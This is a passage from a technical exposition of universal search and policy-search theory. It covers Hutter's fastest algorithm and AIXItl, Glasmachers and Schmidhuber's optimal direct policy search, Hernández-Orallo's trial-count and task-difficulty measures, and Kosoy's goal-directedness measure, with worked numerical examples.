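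For matrices, computing a bound such as 2n³ takes very little time, so on large inputs only the first term matters. If some method provably takes about n² · log n steps, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times the proven bound on large matrices, even if nobody ever discovers the method.

The result is much weaker for programs that have no good time bound that can be computed quickly. Hutter's examples are the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and many numerical methods. One can always use a program's actual running time as the bound, by running the program and counting its steps. Then s(x) is about the same as t(x), and the total is (5 + d) · t(x) + c. This again multiplies the running time by an exponential factor, which is larger than the one in Levin search.

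### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, not even approximately. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* describes a yes-or-no problem of this kind. For any program that solves it in T steps, another needs at most a constant times ln T steps, where ln is the natural logarithm, except perhaps on finitely many inputs. If one program takes 10^1000 steps on some large input, another might take a few thousand. There is also a program much faster than that one, and so on without end. *On recursive bounds for the exceptional values in speed-up* (1994) points out that Blum's original proof gives no way to construct the faster program from the slower one.

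Hutter's algorithm can exist for such a problem because its speed guarantee covers only programs that have proofs. Let T be the running time of Hutter's algorithm on Blum's problem. By Blum's theorem, some program q solves the problem in about ln T steps. If the chosen system of logic had a proof that q is correct, the bound (5 + d) · t(x) + c would apply to q, with its actual running time as t(x). T would then be at most a constant times ln T, plus another constant, which is false once T is large enough. So q is correct but the system has no proof of this, and Blum's theorem therefore shows that the guarantee must be restricted to programs that have proofs.

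For many problems, requiring proofs is not a serious restriction, because algorithm designers usually prove that their algorithms work and often prove a time bound too. But the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, such as translating a poem well, because nobody can prove that a program solves them.

Hutter's algorithm cannot find a proof of its own correctness. It relies on every proof in its system of logic, so a proof that it always gives correct answers would also show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter credits this observation to Peter van Emde Boas.

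The algorithm also shows that a fast program need not be long. Let p\* be the shortest program that provably solves the problem, however slow it is. Hutter's algorithm is only a fixed number of bits longer than p\*, and the running-time bound still holds. In Blum's problem, by contrast, the programs keep getting longer as they get faster.

### AIXItl: choosing policies by proof

Proofs can also help an agent choose a policy. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, gives every program that might be generating its environment the weight 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, and a program that approximates them can never verify that it has reached the right one.

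*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only policies of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action.

One could instead limit the mixture to environments with short and fast programs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter rejects this because such an agent would plan by brute force. In chess, it would take 2^l times as long as a program that examines every sequence of moves, and the theory would guarantee only that it plays at least as well. Exhaustive search programs play very badly unless they have an unreasonable amount of time.

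AIXItl searches through policies directly, so it needs a way to compare them. A policy's value is its expected future reward under AIXI's mixture, which no program can compute exactly. Hutter therefore requires every policy to output an estimate of its own value with each action. A policy qualifies only if there is a proof that its estimate does not exceed its value in any situation. Without this rule, a useless policy could always be selected by outputting a very high estimate. The rule allows underestimates, which can still be useful because a program can approximate the value from below and get closer with more computing time.

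Before its first action, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to length m and keeps the policies that qualify and are at most l bits long. For each action, it runs every remaining policy on the history so far and follows the one with the highest claim. If a policy takes more than t steps, AIXItl stops it and counts its claim as 0.

For example, suppose policy A claims a value of 10 and is worth 12, B claims 8 and is worth 20, and C claims 100 and is worth 1. C is disqualified because it claims more than it is worth. AIXItl follows A rather than B because A claims more, even though B is better.

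Each action takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, since there may be about 2^l policies to run. If l is 40 and t is a million, this is about 10^18 steps, or 35 years at a billion steps per second. The setup takes on the order of m² · 2^m steps, which is more than 10^64 even if the proofs have only 200 bits.

The factor 2^l remains because AIXItl has to run every policy. The policies suggest different actions, and the highest claim can come from a different policy each time. In Hutter's fastest algorithm, all the programs on the list give the same output, so running one is enough. Hutter mentions that algorithm as a theoretical way to remove the factor. With AIXItl as p\*, the algorithm would look for a faster program that provably takes the same actions, which would help only if one exists.

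AIXItl is optimal only in a limited sense. Its claim is always at least as high as that of any policy within the length and time limits that has a proof of at most m bits, but it can earn less reward than such a policy. Suppose policy A correctly claims 10 for a multi-step plan, but claims 0 after the first step, which the rule allows. Policy B then claims 1 for a small immediate reward. AIXItl switches to B, and if this ruins A's plan, it may end up with only 1.

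Hutter discusses a similar difficulty. A policy may have to continue what another began, which can be as hard as taking over someone else's chess game. He expects little trouble if the environment consists of separate episodes, like one game after another. AIXItl can also miss good policies that would take too long to justify high claims, or whose proofs are too long. In 2000 Hutter stated that AIXItl converges to AIXI as its limits grow, but in 2007 he wrote only that he expected this "in some sense".

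### Whether anyone can afford the constants

Replacing a huge constant factor with a huge added constant helps little if the added constant still makes the search too slow to run. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, generally prefers added constants, but he thinks either kind can make universal search infeasible. A year earlier he had compared the situation to an Olympic 100-metre race, where the last runner takes no comfort in being only a constant factor slower than the winner.

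Hutter largely agrees. He calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and presents his work as a warning about O() notation, which ignores constants even as large as 10^42. He also asks whether searching for the programs that are fastest on very large inputs tends to find ones that are slow on inputs of practical size. He thinks Levin search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm suggest that it does, but adds that people may not have found better methods yet.

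Hutter still hopes that his algorithm can be useful, since researchers have applied Levin search successfully despite its large factor. This seems optimistic. The maze program in the previous section was only about 22 bits long because the researchers had chosen suitable instructions. A formal proof that has to cover every input and a time bound is much harder to make that short. Hutter suggests using better theorem provers, which might find a proof without trying all shorter strings. He also speculates that special proofs that are very quick to check could reduce the constants to their logarithms. But most of c comes from the number of strings to try, and faster checking does not reduce that number.

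With blind search, process A would almost certainly find nothing useful in any realistic time. If p\* is a program, process C would just keep running it, and the user would wait up to five times as long as they would by running p\* directly.

Levin search is therefore the better choice when answers are easy to check and a short program is likely to find them. In the example with a 1,000-bit proof, Hutter's algorithm has a better guarantee than Levin search only if p needs more than about 10^278 steps. Hutter's algorithm is the better choice for well-specified problems whose answers can't be checked quickly, but only if a theorem prover can find the proof quickly and the faster program saves more time on later inputs than the search took.

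Hutter thinks that AIXItl can be implemented directly in toy environments at best. Even there, if the agent can return to the start and try again, as in the maze with 952 squares, running each policy to see how well it does takes much less computation. AIXItl has an advantage in principle when the agent cannot start again, because it can compare policies without first trying them out.

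## From 2011: policies whose value can only be estimated

Levin's theorem assumes a conclusive check for each candidate, which an agent in a random environment doesn't have. If a policy gets out of a maze in time on four of its first five attempts, its true success rate might be 0.5 or 0.95. More attempts would narrow the range, but no number of them would give certainty. AIXItl's search for proofs takes too much computation to be practical, so the alternative is to run each policy many times and compare average results.

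### More programs, more time, more episodes

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber extended universal search to random environments in *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (2011). Their method is for tasks made up of episodes, such as separate attempts at a maze. Each episode ends with a number called its success, which can be the total reward. A policy's value is its expected success, which the agent can only estimate from the successes it observes.

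Before each action, a candidate program's tape contains the history so far and a default probability for each possible action. The program may overwrite these probabilities while it runs. When it halts or its time runs out, the agent draws the next action from the probabilities then on the tape. A program that loops forever therefore still counts as a policy and cannot block the search.

The search proceeds in epochs. In each epoch, it does the following:

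1. It takes the first N programs from a fixed list of all programs.
2. It uses each of them as a policy for E episodes, with at most C steps of computing time per action.
3. It picks the program with the highest average success.
4. It uses this program for another X episodes.

The first three steps explore and the last one exploits what the search has found. N, E, C and X all grow without limit from one epoch to the next, subject to two conditions:

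(a) N/E tends to 0.

(b) N · E/X tends to 0.

The first condition requires the number of episodes per program to grow faster than the number of programs, and the second requires exploration's share of all episodes to shrink toward zero.

Let V be the least upper bound of the values of all computable policies. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the value of the chosen program and the average success over all episodes, including exploration, both converge to V in probability. Unlike AIXI, the method needs no model of the environment, and the environment does not have to be computable.

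### The proof

Let ε be a small tolerance, δ a small probability, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of an episode's success. The average of E episodes then has variance at most σ²/E. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance v differs from its mean by d or more with probability at most v/d². With d = ε/4, a program's average is therefore off by ε/4 or more with probability at most 16σ²/(ε²E).

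The search compares N averages, and one bad average can mislead it. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any of the N averages is off by ε/4 or more is at most

(N/E) · 16σ²/ε².

By condition (a), this falls below δ from some epoch onwards.

Now suppose that no average is off by that much. Let A be the best of the N programs and B the one with the highest average. B's value is at least its average minus ε/4. B's average is at least A's average, which is at least A's value minus ε/4. B is therefore at most ε/2 worse than A.

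The last step is to show that A itself gets close to V. Some program with some time limit has a value within ε/2 of V. A larger limit might change what this program does, but another program on the list does the same thing up to the old limit and then halts. Once N and C are large enough to include this second program, A is at least as good. From then on, the chosen program's value is within ε of V with probability at least 1 − δ. Condition (b) extends the result to the average over all episodes, because nearly all of them use the chosen program.

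The proof shows that a suitable epoch exists but gives no rate of convergence. How late that epoch comes depends on where the first good program stands on the list and how much time it needs, and nobody can compute this in advance. The only advantage short programs have is an earlier place on the list. Within an epoch, a 10-bit program gets as much time and as many episodes as a 30-bit one.

Chebyshev's inequality also requires more episodes than necessary when results lie within fixed limits. Suppose success is always between 0 and 1, so σ² is at most 1/4, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For 1,000 programs, Chebyshev's inequality requires 8 million episodes per program, while Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to such results, requires only about 8,500. E could then grow much more slowly than N, as long as it grew faster than log N. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber assume only a finite variance,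 for which Chebyshev's inequality is the natural tool.

### A test with 49 states

They tested the method on a grid of 6 by 8 squares with an exit on the right. In some rows, the first of two actions moves the agent to the right and the second moves it to the left. In the other rows, the actions are swapped. Each action has the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time, and each move leads to one of two squares at random. The agent sees only a 0 or a 1 in each square. Every step adds a random penalty between 0 and 1, so a good policy reaches the exit quickly.

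Glasmachers and Schmidhuber searched through tables that list an action for every combination of recent observations, rather than through all programs. There are 2 such tables for no observations, 4 for one, 16 for two and 256 for three. The best policy is number 128 on the list. It takes the first action if an odd number of the last three observations were 1, and otherwise the second.

They ran 100 epochs with N = 10n, E = n · log(n + 1), rounded up, and X = 10E³, where n is the epoch number. If the logarithm is natural, this gives the following numbers.

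| Epoch | Policies tested | Episodes per policy | Exploration episodes | Exploitation episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 9 | 450 | 7,290 |
| 13 | 130 | 35 | 4,550 | 428,750 |
| 20 | 200 | 61 | 12,200 | about 2.3 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 462 | 462,000 | about 986 million |

Policy 128 entered the search in epoch 13, but the search identified it reliably only from about epoch 20. Before then, each policy was run for fewer episodes, so the highest average often belonged to a policy that had been lucky. In the early epochs, the winning policy's average was far better than its later performance during exploitation.

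Average success over all episodes improved slowly. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber attribute this to the many exploration episodes, but with these settings exploration takes up only about 1 per cent of epoch 13 and less of later epochs. The poor policies exploited in earlier epochs seem a more likely cause.

The settings barely satisfy condition (a). N/E is still above 2 in epoch 100 and falls below 1 only after about 22,000 epochs, so the test succeeded long before the proof would have guaranteed anything. The same settings would be impractical for a longer list, because the millionth program would enter in epoch 100,000, and that epoch alone would need more than 10^12 exploration episodes.

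Glasmachers and Schmidhuber suggest some remedies. The user can put promising programs early on the list. The search can also keep results from earlier epochs if all programs are sure to halt, as tables are. A policy tested in epoch 19 would then need 4 new episodes in epoch 20 instead of 61.

### Levin search with repeated trials

*Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) keeps the time shares of Levin search but changes how policies are checked. In phase k, a policy of L bits still gets 2^(k−L) steps, but these must cover all the trials needed to judge it. Results lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is acceptable if its expected result reaches a threshold, set a fixed tolerance below the best result that any computable policy can achieve.

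The number of trials depends on how much the results vary and how far their average is from the threshold. If results are roughly normally distributed, the number needed is

n = z² · σ²/(r − θ)²,

where r is the policy's expected result, σ² the variance of its results and θ the threshold. The value of z depends on the required confidence and is 1.96 for 95 per cent.

Suppose that one policy succeeds in 80 per cent of trials and another in 70 per cent, and that the threshold is halfway between, at 0.75. For results of 0 or 1, the variance is r · (1 − r). Accepting the good policy takes 1.96² · 0.16/0.05², or about 246 trials. Rejecting the bad one takes about 323, because its results vary more. At half the distance from the threshold, the numbers would be roughly four times as large. A policy exactly at the threshold would need infinitely many trials. (The worked examples in a longer version,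 Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, list about a quarter of what the formula gives. For a success rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.45, for instance, they give 97 trials instead of 385.)

Since r and σ² are not known in advance, the search estimates both after every trial and stops once it has run as many trials as the formula requires. To avoid stopping after one or two lucky results, it starts with two made-up results, a 0 and a 1. With a threshold of 0.75, it rejects a policy that fails its first two trials and accepts one that succeeds in its first ten. Most bad policies therefore need very few trials, and only those close to the threshold need hundreds.

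If S is the expected number of steps per trial and B the number of trials needed to accept the policy, the search takes on the order of

2^L · S · B

steps to find it. For example, a 20-bit policy that takes 1,000 steps per trial would need about a billion steps if one trial settled the matter. With 246 trials it needs about 260 billion, as much as if the program were 8 bits longer. Hernández-Orallo takes the logarithm of this product for the best policy as a measure of how difficult the task is. The time spent on rejecting bad policies does not appear in the formula, because their time limits already cap it. A good policy that runs out of time or fails through bad luck gets another chance in the next phase.

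### Candidates that pass by luck

Accepting a bad policy by luck is a more serious problem, because it ends the search. In the test with 323 trials, a policy with a success rate of 0.7 exceeds the 0.75 threshold about 2.5 per cent of the time. This may be tolerable for one policy, but Levin search tests a great many. The table shows how many trials each candidate needs to keep the chance that any bad one passes at 2.5 per cent.

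| Bad candidates | Expected lucky passes with 323 trials each | Trials each to keep the total risk at 2.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 323 |
| 1,000 | 25 | about 1,380 |
| 1 million | 25,000 | about 2,500 |
| 1 billion | 25 million | about 3,630 |

Testing a thousand times as many candidates takes only about 1,100 more trials per candidate, because the chance that a bad one passes by luck falls exponentially with the number of trials. Testing in two rounds saves most of these extra trials. With 1,000 bad candidates, the search can give each one 323 trials, then give the 25 or so that pass 1,380 new trials each. This takes about 360,000 trials in total instead of 1.4 million. The second round must not reuse the first-round results, because the bad candidates that passed did so by luck.

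Stopping as soon as the results look good enough makes a policy more likely to pass by luck. A policy with a success rate of 0.7 succeeds in all of its first ten trials 2.8 per cent of the time, so it is more likely to pass within ten trials than in the full test of 323. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges both problems and mentions the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. His search does not apply it and only adds some confirming trials, for instance 30, after a policy has passed. A policy with a success rate of 0.7 would succeed in more than 75 per cent of 30 new trials about 28 per cent of the time, so 7 of the 25 policies that passed by luck would probably pass again.

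His theorem therefore establishes only that the search is finite, not that the accepted policy is good with the stated confidence. The theorem also requires knowing the best achievable result, because the search can go on forever if the user sets the threshold higher than any policy can reach. Optimal Direct Policy Search does not need a threshold, but it gives no signal that it has finished.

### Testing every learner on fresh examples

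The same difficulty arises in learning from examples, where researchers had applied Levin's idea earlier. A learner reads labelled examples, such as pictures marked as showing a face or not, and returns a rule for labelling new ones. Leslie Valiant's standard definition, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, requires the rule to have an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

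Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *A Universal Learning Algorithm*, showed that a single algorithm can learn every class of rules in at most a constant times the running time of the best learner for that class. It runs all learners in parallel, as Levin search runs all programs. It tests each learner's rule on fresh examples, because a rule that merely memorised the examples the learner had already seen would make no mistakes on those examples.

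The number of candidates is infinite here, so one cannot divide the permitted error by it. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, used a shrinking allowance instead. His algorithm tests rules directly, in parallel, and discards a rule at its first mistake. The rule in place i on the list must label

m(i) = (2 · ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6))/ε

examples correctly, rounded up. A rule with an error rate above ε gets through with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m(i), which is at most (6/π²) · δ/i². The sum of 1/i² over all places is π²/6, so the total risk is at most δ, however many rules the algorithm tests. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the first rule needs 70 examples and the millionth 623.

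A search for policies could do the same with its prior. If the probability that a policy of L bits passes by luck is limited to δ · 2^(−L), the probability that any policy does so is again at most δ, by the Kraft inequality. In the example with success rates of 0.7 and 0.8, each extra bit of policy length would require about 110 more trials. The search would also have to divide each policy's limit among the phases, because it tests the policy again in each one.

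Goldreich and Ron also claimed in their published theorem that the algorithm was optimal in the number of examples. Soloveichik proved that this is impossible, and they withdrew the claim in 2008. Optimality fails when the right rule is early on the list but takes a very long time to run. The algorithm cannot wait for that rule to finish, because a program that is still running might never halt. It therefore moves on to later rules, which need longer tests and so more examples. If an oracle could reveal which programs halt, m(i) examples would be enough to reach a correct rule in place i.

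Without an oracle, no computable learner that covers all computable rules has such a limit. For every such learner, there is a rule on which it can use more than any given number of examples, depending only on how often each example comes up. With ε and δ at 0.05, this can happen with a probability of about 80 per cent. Some of a universal learner's data therefore only makes up for missing information about which programs halt.

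*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021) describes a later variant, which concerns how fast errors fall as data accumulates. Given n examples, it tests roughly the first log n learning programs on held-out examples. Its error falls at the best possible rate for learners with a given running time, but only once n is large enough. With base-2 logarithms, a million examples are enough to test roughly the first 20 programs, and each additional program requires doubling the number of examples.

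### Why episodes must start afresh

An average over episodes estimates a policy's value only if the episodes are comparable. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber assume that every episode begins in a state drawn from the same distribution, whatever happened before. This assumption is weaker than that of Schmidhuber's earlier solver, which had to return the environment to an exact earlier state. But something still has to reset the environment after each episode, and the environment must not change its behaviour from one episode to the next. For example, if the agent plays against an opponent who learns from every game, the best policy of the last epoch may already lose.

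They also assume that episodes end, and that the expected length of an episode and its variance stay below some limit that holds for all policies. In the six-square maze, a policy that turns on the spot forever violates this assumption, and the search would never finish the episode or try another policy. Limiting the computing time per action does not help, because each turn takes very little time, but a limit of, say, 100 actions per episode does.

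Without resets, the averages can be wrong however many trials go into them. Suppose a delivery robot tries policies in the order of the list, and policy 7 always leaves the charger unplugged. Policy 8 would do well with a full battery, but it always runs after policy 7, so it starts with a low battery and fails. More trials make its average more precise but no closer to its value with a full battery. Hernández-Orallo notes that nobody can reset animals, people or some AI systems between trials. He also lets policies keep their memory from one trial to the next, so that the search can find programs that learn. The results are then no longer independent, so his formula for the number of trials is only an approximation.

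Some mistakes are also permanent. Suppose an agent faces two doors that look the same. Behind one, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it gets nothing and cannot leave. The best policy is a very short program, "go left" or "go right", but any learner must choose its first door without evidence. If it goes left with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q when the reward is on the left and with probability q when the reward is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so no learner can be reliable in both cases, however much computing time it has. If the agent can be reset after each episode, it loses only one episode by choosing the wrong door.

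## From 2015: how hard a good policy is to find

A learner can recognise an acceptable policy even in a random environment, given enough trials. How long the search takes depends on the prior over programs. The simplest learner to analyse draws programs from this prior, tests each one and stops at the first acceptable policy.

### Draws and prior mass

Let M be the prior mass, the total prior probability of all programs that are acceptable policies. Each draw succeeds with probability M. If it fails, the learner is back where it started. The expected number of draws D therefore satisfies

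D = 1 + (1 − M) · D,

which gives D = 1/M. If M is one in a million, the search takes a million draws on average. Single searches vary a lot: about 37 per cent of them are still going after 1/M draws, and about 5 per cent after 3/M.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest acceptable policy. That policy alone has a prior of 2^(−K), so M is at least 2^(−K) and the learner needs at most 2^K draws on average. Each extra bit that every acceptable policy needs doubles the number of draws. Suppose an agent has to get through a maze without a wrong turn, and the right turns follow no pattern. Each extra junction adds about one bit to every acceptable policy, so ten more junctions mean about a thousand times as many draws.

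If only one program is acceptable and the learner tests a million programs per second, a 30-bit policy takes about 18 minutes to find, a 50-bit policy about 36 years, and a 200-bit policy about 5 × 10^46 years. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) suggests 200 bits as a sufficient upper limit for intelligence tests, because it is so hard to search a space that large without prior knowledge.

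### When many programs will do

M can be far larger than 2^(−K), either because many programs behave identically or because different behaviours are all good enough. For example, an agent might read a number from 0 to 1,023 on a sensor and have to go left if the number is at least 500, and right otherwise. Its candidate policies have the form "go left if the reading is at least T". Each is 30 bits long, including 10 bits that specify T, and no program of any other form is acceptable.

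| Readings that occur | Required success rate | Acceptable values of T | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1.07 million |
| All, equally often | 100% | 1 | 1.07 billion |
| All, equally often | 95% | 103 | 10.4 million |
| All, equally often | 90% | 205 | 5.2 million |

In the first row, every T from 1 to 1,000 produces the same behaviour, so the 10 bits for T add almost nothing to the number of draws the learner needs. In the last two rows, the policies behave differently, but their mistakes are rare enough for them to be acceptable. K is 30 in every row, although the number of draws varies by a factor of 1,000.

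A search in order of length may lack this advantage. If all acceptable policies are at least 40 bits long but have a total prior mass of 2^(−20), random draws find one after about a million tests on average. A search by length must first test all the shorter programs, and there can be almost 550 billion of them.

Programs that print the same policy can add only a limited amount to its total weight. Suppose a policy is a fixed list of actions, and the programs that print it have a total weight of 2^(−m). Another program can run all programs side by side, add up the weights of those that print each list, and record a list once its total passes half of 2^(−m). Because all the weights sum to at most 1, it records fewer than 2^(m+1) lists, so about m + 1 bits are enough to specify the position of the right one. The program must also contain m and a fixed part, but for large m it is only slightly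 longer than m bits. Levin's coding theorem is a sharper form of this result.

This short program is extremely slow, however, because it has to run all the others. If the agent must choose each action within a time limit, the program may not be acceptable. The many longer and faster programs can then together have far more prior mass than the shortest one that meets the limit.

Hernández-Orallo's note first defines difficulty as K and then considers counting all acceptable policies. For that version he proposes

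−½ · log₂ (sum of 2^(−2L) over all acceptable policies),

where L is each policy's length. If there is only one acceptable policy, this equals its length. For the 103 policies in the table it gives 26.7 bits, whereas the average number of draws corresponds to 23.3 bits. The formula takes off only half a bit when the number of acceptable programs doubles, although doubling it halves the draws. Squaring the weights keeps the sum finite even if the programs do not form a prefix-free code. If they do, the simpler −log₂ M already has the property that Hernández-Orallo wanted, namely that a policy of L bits is never acceptable for a task of difficulty above L.

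### Length, computing time and trials

The number of draws says nothing about how long each test takes. The measure of difficulty that Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2015, the logarithm of the total search effort, takes this time into account. Many tasks have no definite difficulty without a threshold: how hard it is to play Pac-Man depends on the score one has to reach. Once the threshold is set, the difficulty is the minimum of

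L + log₂ S + log₂ B

over the set of acceptable policies, where L is again a policy's length, S its expected steps per trial and B the number of trials needed to accept it. The 20-bit policy of the previous section, with 1,000 steps per trial and 246 trials, gives 20 + 10 + 8, or about 38 bits. Apart from the trials, this is the logarithm of Solomonoff's conceptual jump size for the policy that is cheapest to find. Like the jump size, it considers one policy at a time, so it can be too high if many others would also do.

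Steps count only while the policy is computing, so a policy can use fewer steps by sleeping. For example, the task might be to press the left or right button as soon as a signal appears. A policy that checks for the signal a million times per second reacts almost at once. One that checks ten times per second and sleeps in between can save nearly 17 bits of log₂ S, but some of its reactions are delayed by up to a tenth of a second. Whether the slower reactions are good enough depends on the threshold.

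The shortest acceptable policy is often not the easiest to find. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the shortest program for addition counts up one step at a time. Adding a million this way takes a million steps, which contributes about 20 bits to the difficulty. Ordinary column addition needs a longer program but far fewer steps, so its total difficulty is lower if the extra instructions add fewer bits than the saved steps remove.

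The difficulty can also depend on how many trials a policy gets, if it keeps its memory between them. Suppose the agent has to write out a fixed text of 10,000 random letters, which it sees after each attempt. With a single trial, an acceptable policy must contain the text, which takes about 47,000 bits. With a hundred trials, a short program that copies the text from the previous trial fails only once. If the text is very short, a program that contains it is shorter than one that copies it, because the text takes fewer bits than the instruction to copy it.

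With unlimited trials, the policy can even be a search that tries all programs in turn and then sticks with the best one. Poor results during the search don't affect the average over infinitely many trials, so this one fixed program would be acceptable in almost any solvable task, provided that early mistakes do no lasting damage. No such task could then have a difficulty above a certain constant. To avoid this, Hernández-Orallo fixes a finite number of trials. If that number is small, the policy has little time to make up for poor results during its search.

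### A task with dots

Researchers have tested many animals, including a dolphin and a sea lion, on choosing the smaller or larger of two quantities. In Hernández-Orallo's version, the agent sees two panels, each with 1 to 16 dots, and has to choose the one with fewer. The dots vary randomly in size, so the panel with fewer dots is not always the lighter one. The agent scores 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

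A program can solve the task perfectly by recognising the dots and counting them. Hernández-Orallo also tried policies that, instead of counting the dots, sample random points on each panel, note how many fall on a dot, and choose the panel that seems lighter. Such a policy scores 0.8675 on average with 100 points per panel, 0.8495 with 50, 0.746 with 10 and 0.575 with one.

Many animal studies treat a success rate of 0.8 as mastery. At that threshold, only the policies with 50 and 100 points are acceptable. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 admits the policy with 10 points, and at 0.55 a single point is enough. At 0.5, always choosing the left panel without looking is enough. More points help only up to a limit, because even a perfect measurement of darkness sometimes favours the wrong panel. That limit is roughly 0.9, estimated from the distribution of dot sizes, so a threshold of 0.95 would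 require something closer to counting.

The threshold also affects which acceptable policy is easiest to find. The four programs have nearly the same length, so the comparison depends mostly on the number of points per trial and the number of trials. The next table shows the product of these two numbers, with the number of trials calculated from the formula in the previous section at 95 per cent confidence. A dash means the policy is not acceptable.

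| Threshold | 1 point | 10 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | – | – | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| 0.7 | – | 3,400 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.55 | 1,500 | 190 | 270 | 440 |

The policy that uses the least computation per trial never takes the least computation in total to find here. At a threshold of 0.7, the policy with 10 points uses a fifth as many points per trial as the one with 50, but it barely passes and needs 344 trials instead of 22. The formula is rough for so few trials, and at 0.8 the difference between 50 and 100 points is negligible. Still, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.55 clearly cuts the search's computation by a factor of about 50, or nearly 6 bits.

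The exact number of points hardly affects the prior mass. If the program specifies this number with 10 bits and more points never lower the score, at least 974 of the 1,024 possible values meet a threshold of 0.8, so a learner that draws programs at random would almost always pick a suitable one.

### Complex environments and simple policies

Sometimes a task is as complex as its solution, as in the C-test, an intelligence test that asks people to continue series of letters. Its difficulty scale uses the Kt of each series. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a difficulty of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has a difficulty of 14. Hernández-Orallo reports that in preliminary experiments, people's success rates correlated with these values and with their results in ordinary IQ tests. This is some evidence that the measure captures what people find hard, at least for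 letter series. But it takes a lot of computation. The developers of a rival test noted that the C-test had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one program of 15 symbols. Hernández-Orallo replies that test designers can do this work in advance.

The solver of a letter series has to find the program that generates it. A good policy for an environment, however, can be much shorter than a description of the environment. Consider a maze of 100 by 100 squares with exactly one route between any two of them. There are so many such mazes that describing a typical one takes more than 16,000 bits. But an agent can get out of any of them within about 20,000 steps by keeping its right hand on the wall, and the program for this is very short. If the agent had to take the shortest route from the start, it would need to know the turns, and the acceptable policies could be much longer.

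Hernández-Orallo treats the environment's complexity as a rough upper limit on the complexity of the simplest acceptable policy. If a program of E bits can simulate the environment, a fixed planning program can use the simulation to work out what to do. Together, the two programs form a policy of about E bits plus the length of the planner.

An environment can be infinitely complex and still have a simple optimal policy. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, sketches an argument about such cases in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a page of short notes. Suppose there is an endless series of rooms, each with one lever that pays 1 per pull and one that pays nothing. Coin tosses decided which lever pays in each room, so no finite program can describe the whole environment. If the agent gets n pulls in room n, a very short policy is enough: try the left lever, and switch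 to the right one if it does not pay. After 1,000 rooms, this policy has wasted at most 1,000 of about 500,000 pulls, and the wasted share keeps falling.

According to Kosoy, a simple policy that is optimal in an infinitely complex environment must also be optimal in infinitely many others. If it were optimal in only one, "the environment in which this policy is optimal" would describe that infinitely complex environment in finitely many bits. The policy is therefore a learning algorithm for a whole class of environments, as in the lever example, where it works whatever the coin tosses were. The argument has a gap, because a finite description is not quite the same as a program. Kosoy thinks a rigorous version would probably need an explicit limit on the learner's losses instead of a claim about the long run.

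Simple environments can also be hard. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, so by the planning argument a short program can play it perfectly. Go's difficulty shows only if computing time counts as well as program length. The game has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and a program that examines them all has a log₂ S of at least 566. A fast program that plays well could be 500 bits longer than that program and still be easier to find.

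### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

So far the task has been given and the policy unknown. Kosoy has also studied the reverse question, how to tell from a policy alone whether it pursues a goal and how well. One version of her measure asks how improbable it is that a program drawn from the prior would do as well, and subtracts the complexity of the goal:

g(π) = maximum over U and V of [log₂(1/P) − K(U, V)].

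Here π is the policy, and U is a utility function that gives every possible history a value between 0 and 1. V is a universal machine whose programs, weighted by length, determine how likely each environment is. P is the prior mass of all policies whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π, and K(U, V) is the length of the shortest program that describes U and V. If P is 2^(−80) for some U and V that together take 50 bits to describe, the policy scores at least 30.

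Without the subtraction, the measure would be useless, because every policy is perfect for the goal of behaving exactly as it does. A description of that goal has to contain the policy, so K(U, V) is about as large as the policy's own complexity. P cannot be smaller than the policy's prior, so the two terms roughly cancel. In the online discussion of the measure, a commenter objected that any policy can be turned into a goal with a few extra bits, so no policy can be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true only for such artificial goals, which give a score near zero, and that a policy scores highly if a simpler goal explains it.

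High scores are rare among random programs. For a fixed U and V, a program drawn from the prior is among the best fraction q with probability at most q. To score at least g with this goal, it must be among the best fraction 2^(−g − K(U, V)). By the Kraft inequality, the probabilities of scoring at least g sum to at most 2^(−g) over all goals and machines. A learner that draws from the prior therefore needs at least 2^g draws on average to find a policy that scores g. Kosoy's own, broader conjecture is that for every computable way of generating policies at random, the complexity of the generating procedure limits the average score.

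She slightly prefers a version that replaces log₂(1/P) with the length of the shortest policy that does as well. Since P is at least 2^(−length), this version's score is never lower by more than a constant. Whether it can be much higher is an open question, for the same reason that M and 2^(−K) can differ.

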